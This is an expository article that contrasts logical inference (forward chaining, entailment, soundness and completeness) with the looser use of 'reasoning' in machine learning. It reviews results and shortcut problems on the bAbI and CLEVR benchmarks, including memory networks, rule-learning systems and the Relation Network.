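# Reasoning in deep-learning benchmarks: task accuracy and logical inference

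## Logical inference and the informal use of "reasoning"

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. Researchers compare networks on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with an answer key. Some benchmarks are labeled "reasoning" because their designers think a person would have to reason to answer the questions, for instance to work out whether one person is another's aunt, or where an object ended up after several people carried it. When a network scores well on one of these benchmarks, its developers often write that it reasons.

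Logicians and people who build theorem-proving programs use "reasoning" more narrowly, to mean deriving a conclusion from stated premises through steps that each preserve truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001), the field of automated reasoning has largely identified its subject with this kind of deduction. A neural network might also reason this way, but whether it does is a separate question from how well it scores on a benchmark.

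### The apple in the kitchen

Two Oxford computer scientists, Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz (2018), in *Ontology Reasoning with Deep Neural Networks*, explain rule-based inference with a household scene. Cut down to its core, the scene has two facts and one rule:

- Mary holds the apple.
- Mary is in the kitchen.
- If someone holds an object and is at some place, the object is at that place too.

For a program, the facts become holds(mary, apple) and isAt(mary, kitchen), and the rule becomes

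$$\mathrm{isAt}(Y, Z) \leftarrow \mathrm{holds}(X, Y) \wedge \mathrm{isAt}(X, Z)$$

where the capital letters are placeholders for any name, the arrow means "if" and the wedge means "and". Datalog is the standard language for facts and rules of this simple form.

Forward chaining is the most direct way to compute with these rules. The program keeps a set of known facts. In each round, it finds every substitution of names for X, Y and Z that turns all of a rule's conditions into known facts, and it adds the matching conclusions to the set. It stops when a round adds nothing new. Here only one fact is about holding, so X must be Mary and Y the apple. The other condition is then isAt(mary, Z), which matches a known fact if Z is the kitchen, so the program adds isAt(apple, kitchen). The next round finds only the same match, so the program halts with three facts.

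Krötzsch's *Modern Datalog* (2025) explains that the order in which a program applies the rules does not affect the final set, and that the process always ends after finitely many rounds, provided that every placeholder in a rule's conclusion also appears among its conditions. If a richer language allows functions in rules, such as "the successor of x", forward chaining can run forever on a question whose answer does not follow. The National University of Singapore's lecture slides *Logical Inference* (2005) call this unavoidable, because a program can confirm every conclusion that follows but cannot always recognise one that does not.

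A fact's reasoning depth is the number of successive rule applications in its shortest derivation, which equals the round in which the fact first appears. The apple's location has depth one. If Mary instead holds a basket containing the apple, and "holds" covers baskets as well as people, the depth is two, because the first round places the basket in the kitchen and the second places the apple there.

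Krötzsch works through a deeper case, finding a common ancestor of Alice and Finley. Alice's parents are Bob and Cho, Cho's parents are Daniel and Eiko, and Finley's mother is Eiko. Round one derives parents from mothers and fathers, round two derives ancestors from parents, round three adds Alice's grandparents to her ancestors, and round four identifies Eiko as the common ancestor. The depth is four, although the derivation applies rules seven times, because depth counts only the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before.

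### Following from the premises

Unlike forward chaining, which is a procedure, entailment is a relation between sentences and does not depend on any program. Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation in which all the premises are true, so one counterexample is enough to refute a claimed entailment. The three premises about Mary do not entail that the apple is red, because they are all true in a situation where Mary stands in the kitchen with a green apple. They do entail that the apple is in the kitchen, because any situation in which the two facts were true and the apple was not in the kitchen would break the rule.

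This works only if the rule is among the premises. Without it, the inference from Mary holding the apple to the apple's location still convinces anyone who knows what holding is, but it depends on the meaning of "holds". If "holds" meant "owns", the apple could be somewhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives a similar example: Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, so Peter is Greg's cousin. Philosophers call this a material consequence, as opposed to a formal one, which is valid whatever the non-logical words mean. A benchmark that leaves its rules unstated therefore tests both knowledge of the rules and the ability to apply them.

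Logicians write $\Gamma \vDash \alpha$ when the premises $\Gamma$ entail the conclusion $\alpha$, and $\Gamma \vdash \alpha$ when some procedure derives $\alpha$ from $\Gamma$. Two properties connect the signs. A procedure is sound if everything it derives is something the premises entail:

$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash \alpha \text{ then } \Gamma \vDash \alpha$$

An inference procedure is sound if it derives only what the premises entail, and complete if it derives everything they entail. Forward chaining on Datalog is both. Krötzsch proves this in two steps. First, the final set of facts satisfies every rule, since otherwise the program would not have stopped. Second, every fact in the final set belongs to any set that contains the starting facts and satisfies the rules, because each round adds only facts that the rules require. The program therefore derives exactly the facts that the premises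 entail.

Soundness and completeness can each fail without the other. If the program had an extra rule that whatever is in the house is in the same room as Mary, it would put a pear from the cellar in the kitchen, so it would be unsound. A program that always quits after one round never outputs anything false, but it is incomplete because it misses the apple in the basket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats incompleteness as unfortunate and unsoundness as the real problem, since an unsound program can produce false conclusions from true information. Users of a sound but incomplete program can rely on everything it outputs and look elsewhere when it outputs nothing, whereas users of an unsound program can't tell which conclusions to trust. In forward chaining, a false conclusion also becomes a premise for the next round.

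If no premise mentions a pear, then in ordinary first-order logic neither "yes" nor "no" follows as the answer to "Is there a pear in the kitchen?" Datalog users normally adopt the closed-world assumption, which counts as false every fact that the premises do not entail, so the answer becomes "no". Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz's full scene also has a rule that nobody can be in two places at once, so there the "no" to "Is Mary in the bedroom?" follows from the premises without this assumption. Under the closed-world assumption every question has a yes-or-no answer, so a program that fails to derive a true fact reports it as false instead of leaving the question unanswered.

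### Training and scoring a network

A benchmark designer can generate thousands of stories like Mary's by varying the people, things and places, and can compute every answer by forward chaining. The network receives a story and a question, coded as numbers, and outputs a number $p$ between 0 and 1, which its developers interpret as the probability that the answer is yes. Training compares $p$ with the correct answer, usually by cross-entropy, an error measure equal to $-\ln p$ when the answer is yes and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is no. If the answer is yes, an output of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The training procedure calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with further examples. In the plain form of this procedure, the error depends only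 on the final answer, not on the rule or any intermediate step, so the network may reach its outputs by whatever computation training produces.

To score a network, experimenters convert each output into an answer. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz, for example, count an output of 0.5 or more as "true". Accuracy is the share of test items for which the network's answer matches the key. Experimenters keep test items out of the training set so that merely memorizing the training examples does not raise a network's accuracy.

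Accuracy can mislead when one answer is much commoner than the other. In a set of family-tree problems that Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz generated, fewer than three per cent of the inferences are positive for most of the relations. Imagine 1,000 such questions, 30 of which have the answer "yes". A program that always outputs "no" reaches 97% accuracy and never finds a single relation. Now take a network that finds 20 of the 30 and wrongly outputs "yes" for 10 others. Its accuracy is 98%, barely better, although it does far more of the work. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score as well. It combines precision, the share of the network's "yes" answers that are right (20 of 30), with recall, the share of the true relations that it finds (also 20 of 30):

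$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This network scores 0.67, and the program that always outputs "no" scores zero.

Precision resembles a measured version of soundness, and recall a measured version of completeness. But soundness covers every problem that the task's definition allows, so one wrong derivation refutes it, while precision describes only a sample. What can be inferred from the sample depends on where it came from. If one procedure generates both the training items and the test items, the test is in-distribution and ordinary statistics apply. A network that makes no mistake on 1,000 independently generated items has, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 0.3% on further items from the same generator. This calculation gives no bound for stories that the generator rarely or never produces, such as one with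 nine nested baskets.

### Shortcuts

A network can do well on an in-distribution test for reasons unrelated to the task its designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, a star appeared at the top right or bottom left, and a moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the researchers placed the shapes elsewhere, because it had learned to classify by position. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data indicated that shape was the intended one.

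Geirhos and colleagues call a decision rule a shortcut if it passes the in-distribution test but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. The apple stories could easily allow one. Suppose the generator always mentions the holder's location last. A network that outputs "yes" whenever the question names the last place in the story will always be right, even on stories it has never seen, without using the fact that Mary holds anything. Adding a final sentence that puts John in the garden would make this rule fail.

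Real benchmarks have contained shortcuts of this sort. The Stanford Natural Language Inference collection (SNLI) consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Whether it follows depends on how people ordinarily understand the sentences, which is a looser standard than logical entailment. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small language model trained on both sentences reached 89.4% accuracy. The same model trained on the hypothesis without the premise reached 61.6%, where chance is 33.3%. The researchers conclude that 61.6% is the proper baseline for the task. Their experiment shows that the shortcut existed, but not how much the model trained on both sentences relied on it.

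Generating problems from logical rules does not remove the difficulty, because the generator introduces regularities of its own. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) started with generated logic problems in which superficial and structural features correlated strongly with whether a proof existed. To balance the set, the researchers made some provable problems unprovable by removing rules or facts until no proof remained, keeping the depth the same where they could. They also made unprovable problems provable by adding a single rule that completed a proof, then deleting another rule with the same conclusion so that the addition would not itself reveal the answer. These changes reduced the correlations, but the researchers warn that a network might still exploit subtler combinations of features.

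By October 2026, it was well known that large language models could reach high accuracy through spurious correlations, and *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats this as well documented. The study distinguishes it from contamination, in which a benchmark's questions or close copies of them appear in the training text. Contamination inflates a score even if the benchmark contains no spurious correlations that a model could exploit.

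A common remedy is to test outside the training distribution. For rule-based tasks, this often means training on short derivations and testing on longer ones, or testing on combinations of rules that never occurred together in training. Researchers call success on such tests systematic generalisation. Forward chaining generalises this way automatically, since a longer chain only requires more rounds of the same procedure.

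### Three things the word refers to

In the field of automated reasoning, "reasoning" means derivation by proof rules. For example, Herbert Robbins, Alfred Tarski and others had failed to settle whether every Robbins algebra, a structure defined by three equations, is also a Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Mathematicians had already shown that proving one particular formula would settle the question. Given that formula as its target, a program called EQP found the proof without further help, as William McCune reported in 1997. The proof is the evidence that EQP reasoned, and anyone can check it line by line. In the apple example, this sense of "reasoning" covers the match, the rule and the conclusion.

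In much of machine learning, "reasoning" refers to success on a prediction task. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz criticized this usage in 2018, writing that learning-based work, with a few recent exceptions, had a quite informal notion of reasoning, "often simply identified with a particular kind of prediction task", such as answering questions about a text or a picture. They contrasted it with the older understanding of reasoning as applied proof theory. Under the informal usage, a network that outputs 0.97 for "Is the apple in the kitchen?" and does as well on thousands of similar questions reasons about the locations of objects, regardless of how it computes its answers.

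They granted that the conclusions of formal inference are certain and that, under ideal conditions, a symbolic reasoner finds all of them. But they did not argue for a return to symbolic programs, because practical data are often incomplete, contradictory or uncertain. Symbolic programs have difficulty with such data, while a trained network still gives a usable prediction. They therefore trained a network to approximate entailment, with a target output of 1 exactly when the rules and facts entail the statement in question. This defines the right answers, but training determines how the network reaches them.

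Since about 2022, "reasoning" has also come to refer to the writing of intermediate steps. A language model is a network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) describes chain-of-thought prompting, the technique that made this usage common. The user puts a few worked examples before the question. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The example states that two cans hold six balls and that five plus six is eleven, then gives the answer. The model then writes out its own steps, and its accuracy on arithmetic and symbolic problems rises, sometimes sharply. For some models, the phrase "Let's think step by step" has a similar effect without any examples. Developers have since trained models to produce long intermediate texts, called traces,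 and market these models as reasoning models.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, traces this history through the influential papers and finds that the use of "reasoning" has come to depend on the format of a model's output rather than on any logical process. Højer prefers to speak of inference in the statistical sense, one of several redefinitions from 2025 and 2026. The researchers who introduced chain-of-thought prompting had cautioned, in a passage Huang and Chang quote, that the technique "does not answer whether the neural network is actually reasoning".

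A trace about the apple might state that Mary has the apple, that Mary is in the kitchen, and that the apple is therefore in the kitchen. It looks just like a derivation produced by forward chaining. But forward chaining can add a fact only if a rule allows it, whereas a language model can write any sentence next and produces a valid step only if training has made it likely. A reader can check the steps in the finished trace, but can't tell from the text alone whether the model's answer depended on them.

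Huang and Chang observe that researchers who write about language models often use "reasoning" to mean informal reasoning, which draws on intuition, experience and common sense, and do not always say so. Their survey concentrates on what they call informal deductive reasoning, in which the conclusion is certain if the premises are true. This applies formal logic's standard to the conclusion but a looser one to the steps.

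### Bottou's middle ground

Some years before chain-of-thought prompting, Léon Bottou proposed a middle way between the strict and loose uses of "reasoning". In *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning*, Bottou (2011) observes that people often confuse the ability to reason with the ability to make logical inferences. Someone who sees a scene or hears a sentence can afterwards explain in formal terms how its parts relate, but there is no evidence that they carried out a formal analysis at the time. Bottou infers a middle layer that is already a form of reasoning but not yet a logical one. Part of its appeal is computational, since logical inference often has to search an enormous space of formulas and people evidently understand sentences without doing so.

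Bottou says a plausible definition of reasoning is "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". "Algebraically" means that there are parts and rules for combining them, as numbers combine under addition. The parts are premises and conclusions in logic, and trained modules in Bottou's main examples. In face recognition, for instance, pictures labelled with a person's name are scarce, but it is easy to collect pairs of faces that show either the same person or different people. Two faces in one photograph usually belong to different people, and faces in successive frames of a video usually belong to one person. An engineer can use these pairs to train one module that condenses a face into a compact description and another that compares two descriptions. The engineer then connects the first module to a new one that outputs names and trains the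 combination on the few labelled pictures, so that knowledge acquired by comparing faces helps to name them.

Bottou calls any space of models, together with composition rules that match it to a space of questions, a "reasoning system". Examples include first-order logic, probability theory, Newtonian mechanics and the ability to work out how a scene would look from another viewpoint. Bottou notes that mythology and astrology also qualify, though they are unlikely to predict anything useful. The definition has no counterpart to soundness, so a system can reason in Bottou's sense and be wrong about everything. Bottou accepts that reasoning systems, like statistical models, differ in predictive ability, and recommends choosing one to suit the application and enriching its operations step by step rather than searching for a single all-purpose framework.

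Bottou's definition is more demanding than the prediction-task usage in one respect, because it requires a new question. In the face example, that means a new task, naming people after training on comparing them. If one module has learned to report who holds an object and another to report where a person is, the two joined together can locate the apple, a question on which neither was trained. Bottou's definition clearly applies here, even though there is no rule about held objects. It applies less obviously to a single network that trains on apple stories and then answers more stories from the same generator, since the test items are new but the kind of question is the same.

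## bAbI: questions about small generated stories

bAbI is a widely used set of twenty question-answering tasks, a large part of which consists of stories much like the one about Mary and the apple. Weston, Bordes and colleagues built the tasks at Facebook AI Research and described them in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). Borrowing from software testing, they designed each task to check one skill in the simplest possible way, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. The skills include chaining facts, counting, deduction, induction and finding a route.

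### How the tasks work

A simulator that works like a text adventure game generates the stories. Its characters walk between places and pick up, drop or hand over objects, under constraints that keep the world coherent, such as not letting a character take an object that someone else has. It might generate the commands "joe go playground; bob go office; joe get football". A simple grammar turns these into English sentences, choosing among synonyms such as "grabbed" and "took". The simulator records where everyone and everything is, so it can compute the right answer to each question. The vocabulary has about 150 words, and a story typically involves four people, six places and three objects.

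Three of the published samples, retold briefly:

- Task 2, two supporting facts: John is in the playground and picks up the football, while Bob goes to the kitchen. Where is the football? In the playground.
- Task 15, basic deduction: Sheep fear wolves, cats fear dogs and mice fear cats. Gertrude is a sheep. What does Gertrude fear? Wolves.
- Task 19, path finding: The kitchen is north of the hallway, and the den is east of it. What is the way from the den to the kitchen? West, then north.

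Gertrude's story contains every premise its answer needs, as long as "sheep fear wolves" covers all sheep. The football story, like the apple story without its rule, leaves out a needed premise, that a carried object goes where its carrier goes. The route depends on knowing that if the den is east of the hallway, the hallway is west of the den. Weston and colleagues intended the training examples to supply such knowledge. In the induction task, the expected answer does not follow even with sensible background rules. Lily is a white swan and Greg is a swan, and the expected answer is that Greg is white, but the story does not rule out that he is black.

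Each task has 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions from the same simulator, so the test is in-distribution. Weston and colleagues counted a task as passed at 95% accuracy, which allows 50 wrong answers. They acknowledged in a footnote that both this threshold and the number of training examples are arbitrary.

The bAbI paper says that a learner that solves all the tasks is "not necessarily close to full reasoning", but that one that fails any of them will probably fail on real tasks that need the same skill. It encourages researchers to test successful methods on real data as well. It discourages hand-coded solutions, because the tasks are meant to measure whether a system can discover the rules from examples.

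### Early neural scores

Weston and colleagues first tried a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text word by word while updating a store of numbers. It averaged 49% accuracy but reached only 8% on path finding, about what guessing would give. *Reasoning in Vector Space* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2015) treats each route in path finding as two steps in the four compass directions. Twelve of the sixteen combinations do not double back, so a random choice among them would be right about one time in twelve.

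A Memory Network did much better. It stores the sentences separately, picks the one that best matches the question, then picks another that matches both the question and the sentence already picked, and chooses an answer word. The best version averaged 93% and passed sixteen tasks, but it had the extra help of training data that marked the sentences relevant to each question. It still scored only 65% on positional reasoning (the relative positions of colored shapes) and 36% on path finding.

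Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, removed the need for these markings. Their network represents the question as a list of numbers $u$ and each sentence as a list $m_i$, and gives each sentence a weight

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u \cdot m_i}}{\sum_j e^{u \cdot m_j}}$$

which is large when the two lists match well. It adds a weighted combination of the sentences to $u$ and repeats the process, usually three times. In one of their examples John takes some milk and later moves to the hallway, and the question is where the milk is. The first two passes put nearly all the weight on the sentence about taking the milk, and the third put it all on the move to the hallway. A rule-based derivation would use the same two facts. Cutting the network to a single pass also raised its average error from 13.3% to 25.8%, which is fair evidence that it combined sentences. The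 weights do not reveal what rule, if any, it applied to them.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared results for two sizes of training set:

| Network | Mean accuracy, 1,000 examples per task | Mean accuracy, 10,000 examples per task | Tasks below the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 48.7% | 63.6% | 20, then 16 |
| End-to-end memory network, one model for all tasks | 87.6% | 92.5% | 11, then 6 |
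| Memory Network with relevant sentences marked | 93.3% | 96.8% | 4, then 2 |

Other networks also improved with more training examples. The accuracy of the best model in *Gated End-to-End Memory Networks* (2016) rose from 87.3% to 96.3%. The effect was greatest on the hardest tasks. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) reports that Neural Reasoner scored 17.3% on path finding after 1,000 examples and 87.0% after 10,000. More examples might help a network learn a general rule, but in such a small world they also cover more of the situations that the simulator can produce, so test stories resemble training stories more closely. An in-distribution test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

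On some tasks, the end-to-end network failed badly with some random starting parameters but not with others, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained it ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error.

### From prerequisite to scoreboard

Later papers treated the scores as measures of reasoning. *Towards Neural Network-based Reasoning* (2015) introduced Neural Reasoner and used the two hardest tasks "to test the reasoning ability" of the network. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (2016) noted that the tasks were prerequisites and compared networks by the number of tasks they failed, with its best network failing one. The paper on the Relation Network, the subject of the next section, also reported a bAbI score.

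Progress was slower with small training sets. *Question Dependent Recurrent Entity Network for Question Answering* (2017) still called learning from 1,000 examples without marked sentences an open problem. In *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products* (2018), a single model trained on all twenty tasks had an error below 5%. "Reason" in that title means answering bAbI questions, with each task representing a different form of reasoning. The model's memory had three operations, and removing them in turn showed that the write operation alone was enough for most of the tasks. Results on path finding remained unstable, with some random starts leading to perfect accuracy and others getting stuck.

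### Networks that saw half the problem

If a network can answer without reading the story, its score does not show whether it can draw conclusions from the story. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested for this with another variety of memory network. They trained it on the intact data, on data with scrambled stories, where only the question was informative, and on data with randomly assigned questions, where only the story was informative.

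On size reasoning, the network given only the question scored 91%, and the network given both the story and the question scored 93%. A typical question asks whether the chocolate fits in the box. In the sample stories in Lee et al. and Sukhbaatar et al., the chocolate is always smaller than the box, so the sizes probably stay the same from story to story and the network probably learned them.

The scores without the question were also high: above 50% on most tasks, 86% on the two-fact task, 94% on one of the pronoun tasks and 100% on the task about motives. In the two-fact story that Lee and colleagues print, the football is the only object anyone picks up, so a reader can guess that the question will be about it. A network that exploited this would still have to work out where the football was. The high scores therefore show that the question was often redundant, but not that the network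 skipped the inference. On a few tasks the comparison means little because the network did badly even with all the information. On the three-fact task, for example, it scored 39% with all the information and 60% without the question.

Kaushik and Lipton recommend that anyone who proposes a benchmark or a model report such baselines. They suspect that authors have an incentive to omit them, since a paper that introduces a dataset may be easier to publish without an unflattering comparison.

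### Writing the inference by hand

Lee and colleagues looked at what the tasks require and found that most of them reduce to one pattern. If the football belongs to Mary and Mary belongs to the garden, then the football belongs to the garden. They gave each name a list of numbers of length one, written as a column, and stored "the football belongs to Mary" as the matrix $fm^T$. Multiplying two stored facts then carries out the inference:

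$$(fm^T)(mg^T) = f(m^Tm)g^T = fg^T$$

because $m^Tm = 1$. Fear among animals, size and motive fit the same scheme. Positional reasoning and path finding do not, because north–south and east–west each form separate chains. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is why memory networks struggled with them.

Their program scored 100% on eighteen tasks and at least 99.5% on the other two, where they attribute the errors to mistakes in the answer key and ambiguous stories. The sentences are so regular that standard parsing software translated all of them correctly. But people designed the inference steps, so a companion paper, *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*, warns against comparing the result directly with a trained network's.

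### Learning the rules from stories

Mitra and Baral, in *Addressing a Question Answering Challenge* (2016), tried to learn the missing rules themselves. A statistical parser analyses each sentence, and a hand-written procedure converts the result into dated facts, such as that Mary grabs the football at time 1. The system reasons about these facts in the Event Calculus, a logic for actions and their effects. One of its two general rules states that a condition continues until something ends it:

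$$\mathrm{holdsAt}(F, T{+}1) \leftarrow \mathrm{holdsAt}(F, T) \wedge \text{not } \mathrm{terminatedAt}(F, T)$$

The "not" succeeds when the program cannot derive that $F$ has ended. Answer set programming, the rule language Mitra and Baral used, allows such conditions.

The remaining rules come from inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that, together with the known facts, entail the right answers and exclude the wrong ones. Suppose that Mary grabs a football at time 1, takes an apple at time 3 and leaves the football at time 5, and that the answers list what Mary is carrying after each stage. The learner first guesses the facts that would explain the answers: carrying the football began at 1, carrying the apple began at 3, and carrying the football ended at 5. It then collects what happened at those times. Finally it replaces the names with placeholders and deletes every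 condition it can spare. The result includes

$$\mathrm{initiatedAt}(\mathrm{carry}(X, Y), T) \leftarrow \mathrm{happensAt}(\mathrm{take}(X, Y), T)$$

which means that taking something starts the carrying of it.

Mitra and Baral's system averaged 99.68% and answered every question correctly in nineteen of the twenty tasks, after they corrected two wrong answers in one test set. For path finding, it learned two rules and reused rules about opposite directions from an earlier task. It scored 93.6% on the remaining task, induction. When one frog is yellow and another grey, the learned rule gives a third frog both colors, but the correct answer in the key is the color of the most recently mentioned example. A Memory Network scored 100% on this task, which Mitra and Baral attribute to its searching the story backwards from the end. Its higher accuracy comes from matching a convention of the story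 generator, since the story doesn't determine the third frog's color.

Learning the rules took considerable manual work. For every task, Mitra and Baral declared by hand which predicates could appear in a rule's conclusion and which in its conditions. In two tasks, they also used the sentences marked as relevant. The learner could not handle 1,000 stories at once, and Mitra and Baral (2018), in *Incremental and Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Mutually Distinct Examples*, acknowledge that they had to find a workable batch size for each task by trial. Their new algorithm handled all 1,000, took at most 17 minutes per task, and matched the old accuracy with between one and 26 rules for each task it had to learn.

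Basu, Varanasi and colleagues (2020) used no training in *SQuARE*. Their program matches each parsed sentence against VerbNet, a large dictionary of English verbs that describes their meanings with a fixed set of predicates. People wrote the common-sense rules about possession and location, along with a definition of "is", which VerbNet lacks. The program answered every question correctly in the five tasks they tried and printed a proof for each answer. On the three-fact task it took about two and a half minutes per question.

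In the same tradition, Yang and colleagues (2023) combined a language model with hand-written rules and reached 99.99% accuracy (see also the section on family relations). Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, kept the language model but replaced the hand-written rules with learned ones. Given a few sample translations, Llama 3.3, an open language model, converts each sentence into a logical fact. It also produces the declarations that Mitra and Baral had written by hand. The rule learner ILASP then searches for a short set of rules that gives the right answers. People still supplied the prompts, the conversion scheme and the Event Calculus rules.

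The system learned fifteen tasks perfectly without further help, including path finding, in an average of 40 seconds each. It solved the counting task after the researchers added a definition of how many items a person carries. It failed on the two-fact and three-fact tasks and one about giving objects because the number of candidate rules became too large. It therefore could not solve the football story, on which the best end-to-end memory networks had an error rate of 0.3% after 10,000 examples.

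### Why equal scores can hide different abilities

The positional reasoning task shows how a program of explicit rules can pass with the wrong rules. The natural solution includes the rule that if X is above Z and Z is above Y, then X is above Y. This rule can be applied to its own conclusions, so it covers chains of any length. Borroto and colleagues could not get ILASP to learn it in reasonable time. They reformulated the problem to allow rules that are not applied to their own conclusions, and the resulting program scored 97.8%, above the pass mark. They note that it does not generalise as the intended solution would.

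Mitra and Baral's system scored 100% on path finding, and a larger end-to-end memory network that Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples scored 97.7%, both passing scores. Mitra and Baral's main rule describes the effect of a single move, so the system can reapply it at each step of a longer route. The network chooses its answer from a fixed list in which each combination of directions counts as one word. If every training route has two steps, the list contains no three-step routes, so the network cannot output one however well it has learned the task.

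The systems would compare differently on stories with new verbs. To work out who "she" refers to, Mitra and Baral's system learned one rule for each of the five verbs of motion in the training stories. These rules fail on other verbs, as Mitra and Baral point out. The end-to-end network has no numbers to represent a word outside its dictionary. Basu and colleagues' program could use VerbNet's entry for the verb, and Llama would probably translate the sentence correctly because it has seen the word in other texts. These differences don't affect bAbI scores because the test stories use the same grammar and verbs as the training stories.

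## CLEVR and the Relation Network

*CLEVR* applies the bAbI approach to pictures. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) generated 100,000 images of simple solid shapes and about a million questions about them. They named the collection after Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Networks could similarly exploit cues in earlier collections of questions about photographs. If questions about what covers the ground mostly accompany pictures of snow, a network can output "snow" without using the picture.

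### A question and its program

Each picture shows between three and ten objects. An object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colors, which makes 96 kinds. The generator places the objects itself, so it has a complete record of every scene. It builds each question from a small program that computes the answer from this record, then uses a template to put the program into English. For "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" the program looks like this:

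```
query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube,
    relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))))
```

The computation runs from the inside out. `scene` returns all the objects, `filter_shape` keeps the cylinders, and `unique` checks that there is exactly one. `relate` returns everything behind that cylinder. The outer functions keep the cubes among those objects, check that there is only one, and return its color. "Behind" has an exact geometric definition based on the direction the camera points. The scene record and the function definitions therefore entail the answer, and running the program derives it. A network normally receives only the picture and the English question, plus the right answer during training.

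Johnson and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts. Their generator rejects questions in which a phrase such as "the cube" could refer to several objects, and it evens out the answers within each family of questions. Some shortcuts remain. In the sample picture for the question above, both cubes are brown, so a network that finds either one answers correctly. For each question, they computed the shortest version of the program that still gives the right answer for that picture. The networks' errors increased with the length of this shortened program, but the length of the original program made no apparent difference.

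Johnson and colleagues also trained networks on scenes in which cubes and cylinders had separate sets of four colors, then tested them with the sets swapped. The best network's accuracy on questions about the colors of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%. This network scored 68.5% overall on the standard test and did little better than guessing on questions that compare an attribute of two objects. They added that accuracy on CLEVR is not an end in itself, since a hand-made program could do well on it and be useless elsewhere.

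### Comparing every pair

The Relation Network passed this score by a wide margin within a year. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, built it at DeepMind around one formula:

$$a = f_\phi\Big(\sum_{i,j} g_\theta(o_i, o_j, q)\Big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, the $o$'s are "objects", $a$ is the answer, and $f$ and $g$ are small networks with trainable parameters $\phi$ and $\theta$. The computation for a CLEVR question has five steps:

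1. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, reduces the picture to a grid of 8 × 8 cells with 24 numbers each. Each cell, labeled with its position, counts as an object, even if it contains only background or half a cube.
2. An LSTM turns the question into a list of numbers, $q$.
3. The network $g$ takes two cells and $q$ and outputs another list of numbers, which Santoro and colleagues call a relation. It does this for all 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs, with the same parameters each time.
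4. The Relation Network adds up the 4,096 lists.
5. The network $f$ converts the sum into a score for each possible answer.

Suppose the question is whether any rubber thing is the same size as the yellow metal cylinder. A suitable $g$ would output 1 if the first cell contained the yellow cylinder and the second a rubber thing of equal size, and 0 otherwise. The sum would count the matches, and $f$ would output "yes" if the count was above zero. Training may not produce this $g$, but the architecture can easily express such a solution. An ordinary network would have to learn the comparison separately for every pair of positions.

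The accuracies on CLEVR, in per cent, were:

| | All questions | Counting | Comparing attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority vote | 92.6 | 86.7 | 96.0 |
| Most frequent answer for the type of question | 41.8 | 34.6 | 51.3 |
| LSTM that sees only the question | 46.8 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| Best network in the original CLEVR study | 68.5 | 52.2 | 52.3 |
| The same design, retrained by Santoro and colleagues | 76.6 | 64.4 | 75.4 |
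| Relation Network | 95.5 | 90.1 | 97.1 |

Santoro and colleagues report an improvement of 27 percentage points over the older network's 68.5%. The improvement is 19 points over their own better-tuned version of that network.

In a second test, Santoro and colleagues replaced the picture with a table of every object's position, color, shape, material and size. The Relation Network scored 96.4%. The generator's own program would answer every question correctly from this table, so the remaining 3.6% are failures to compute the answer from complete information. Santoro and colleagues attribute many of the errors on pictures to hidden objects and to questions that need precise positions, but hidden objects can't explain the errors on the table, because it lists every object.

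### The control experiment and the other tasks

CLEVR does not label its questions as relational or non-relational, so Santoro and colleagues made a simpler dataset, Sort-of-CLEVR, that does. Each picture contains six flat squares or circles, each in a different color. A non-relational question is about a single object, for example what shape the gray object is. A relational question might be about the shape of the object farthest from the gray one, or how many objects have the same shape as the green one.

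The Relation Network scored above 94% on both relational and non-relational questions. A control network with the same convolutional part and an ordinary multi-layer network in place of the pairwise module matched it on the non-relational questions but reached only 63% on the relational ones. On questions about the closest and farthest objects, where the answer is always "square" or "circle", the control scored 52.3%, about chance. This comparison is better evidence than the CLEVR score alone because it links the gain to the pairwise design. It does not show whether $g$ learned a general relation or learned which combinations of these few shapes go with which answers.

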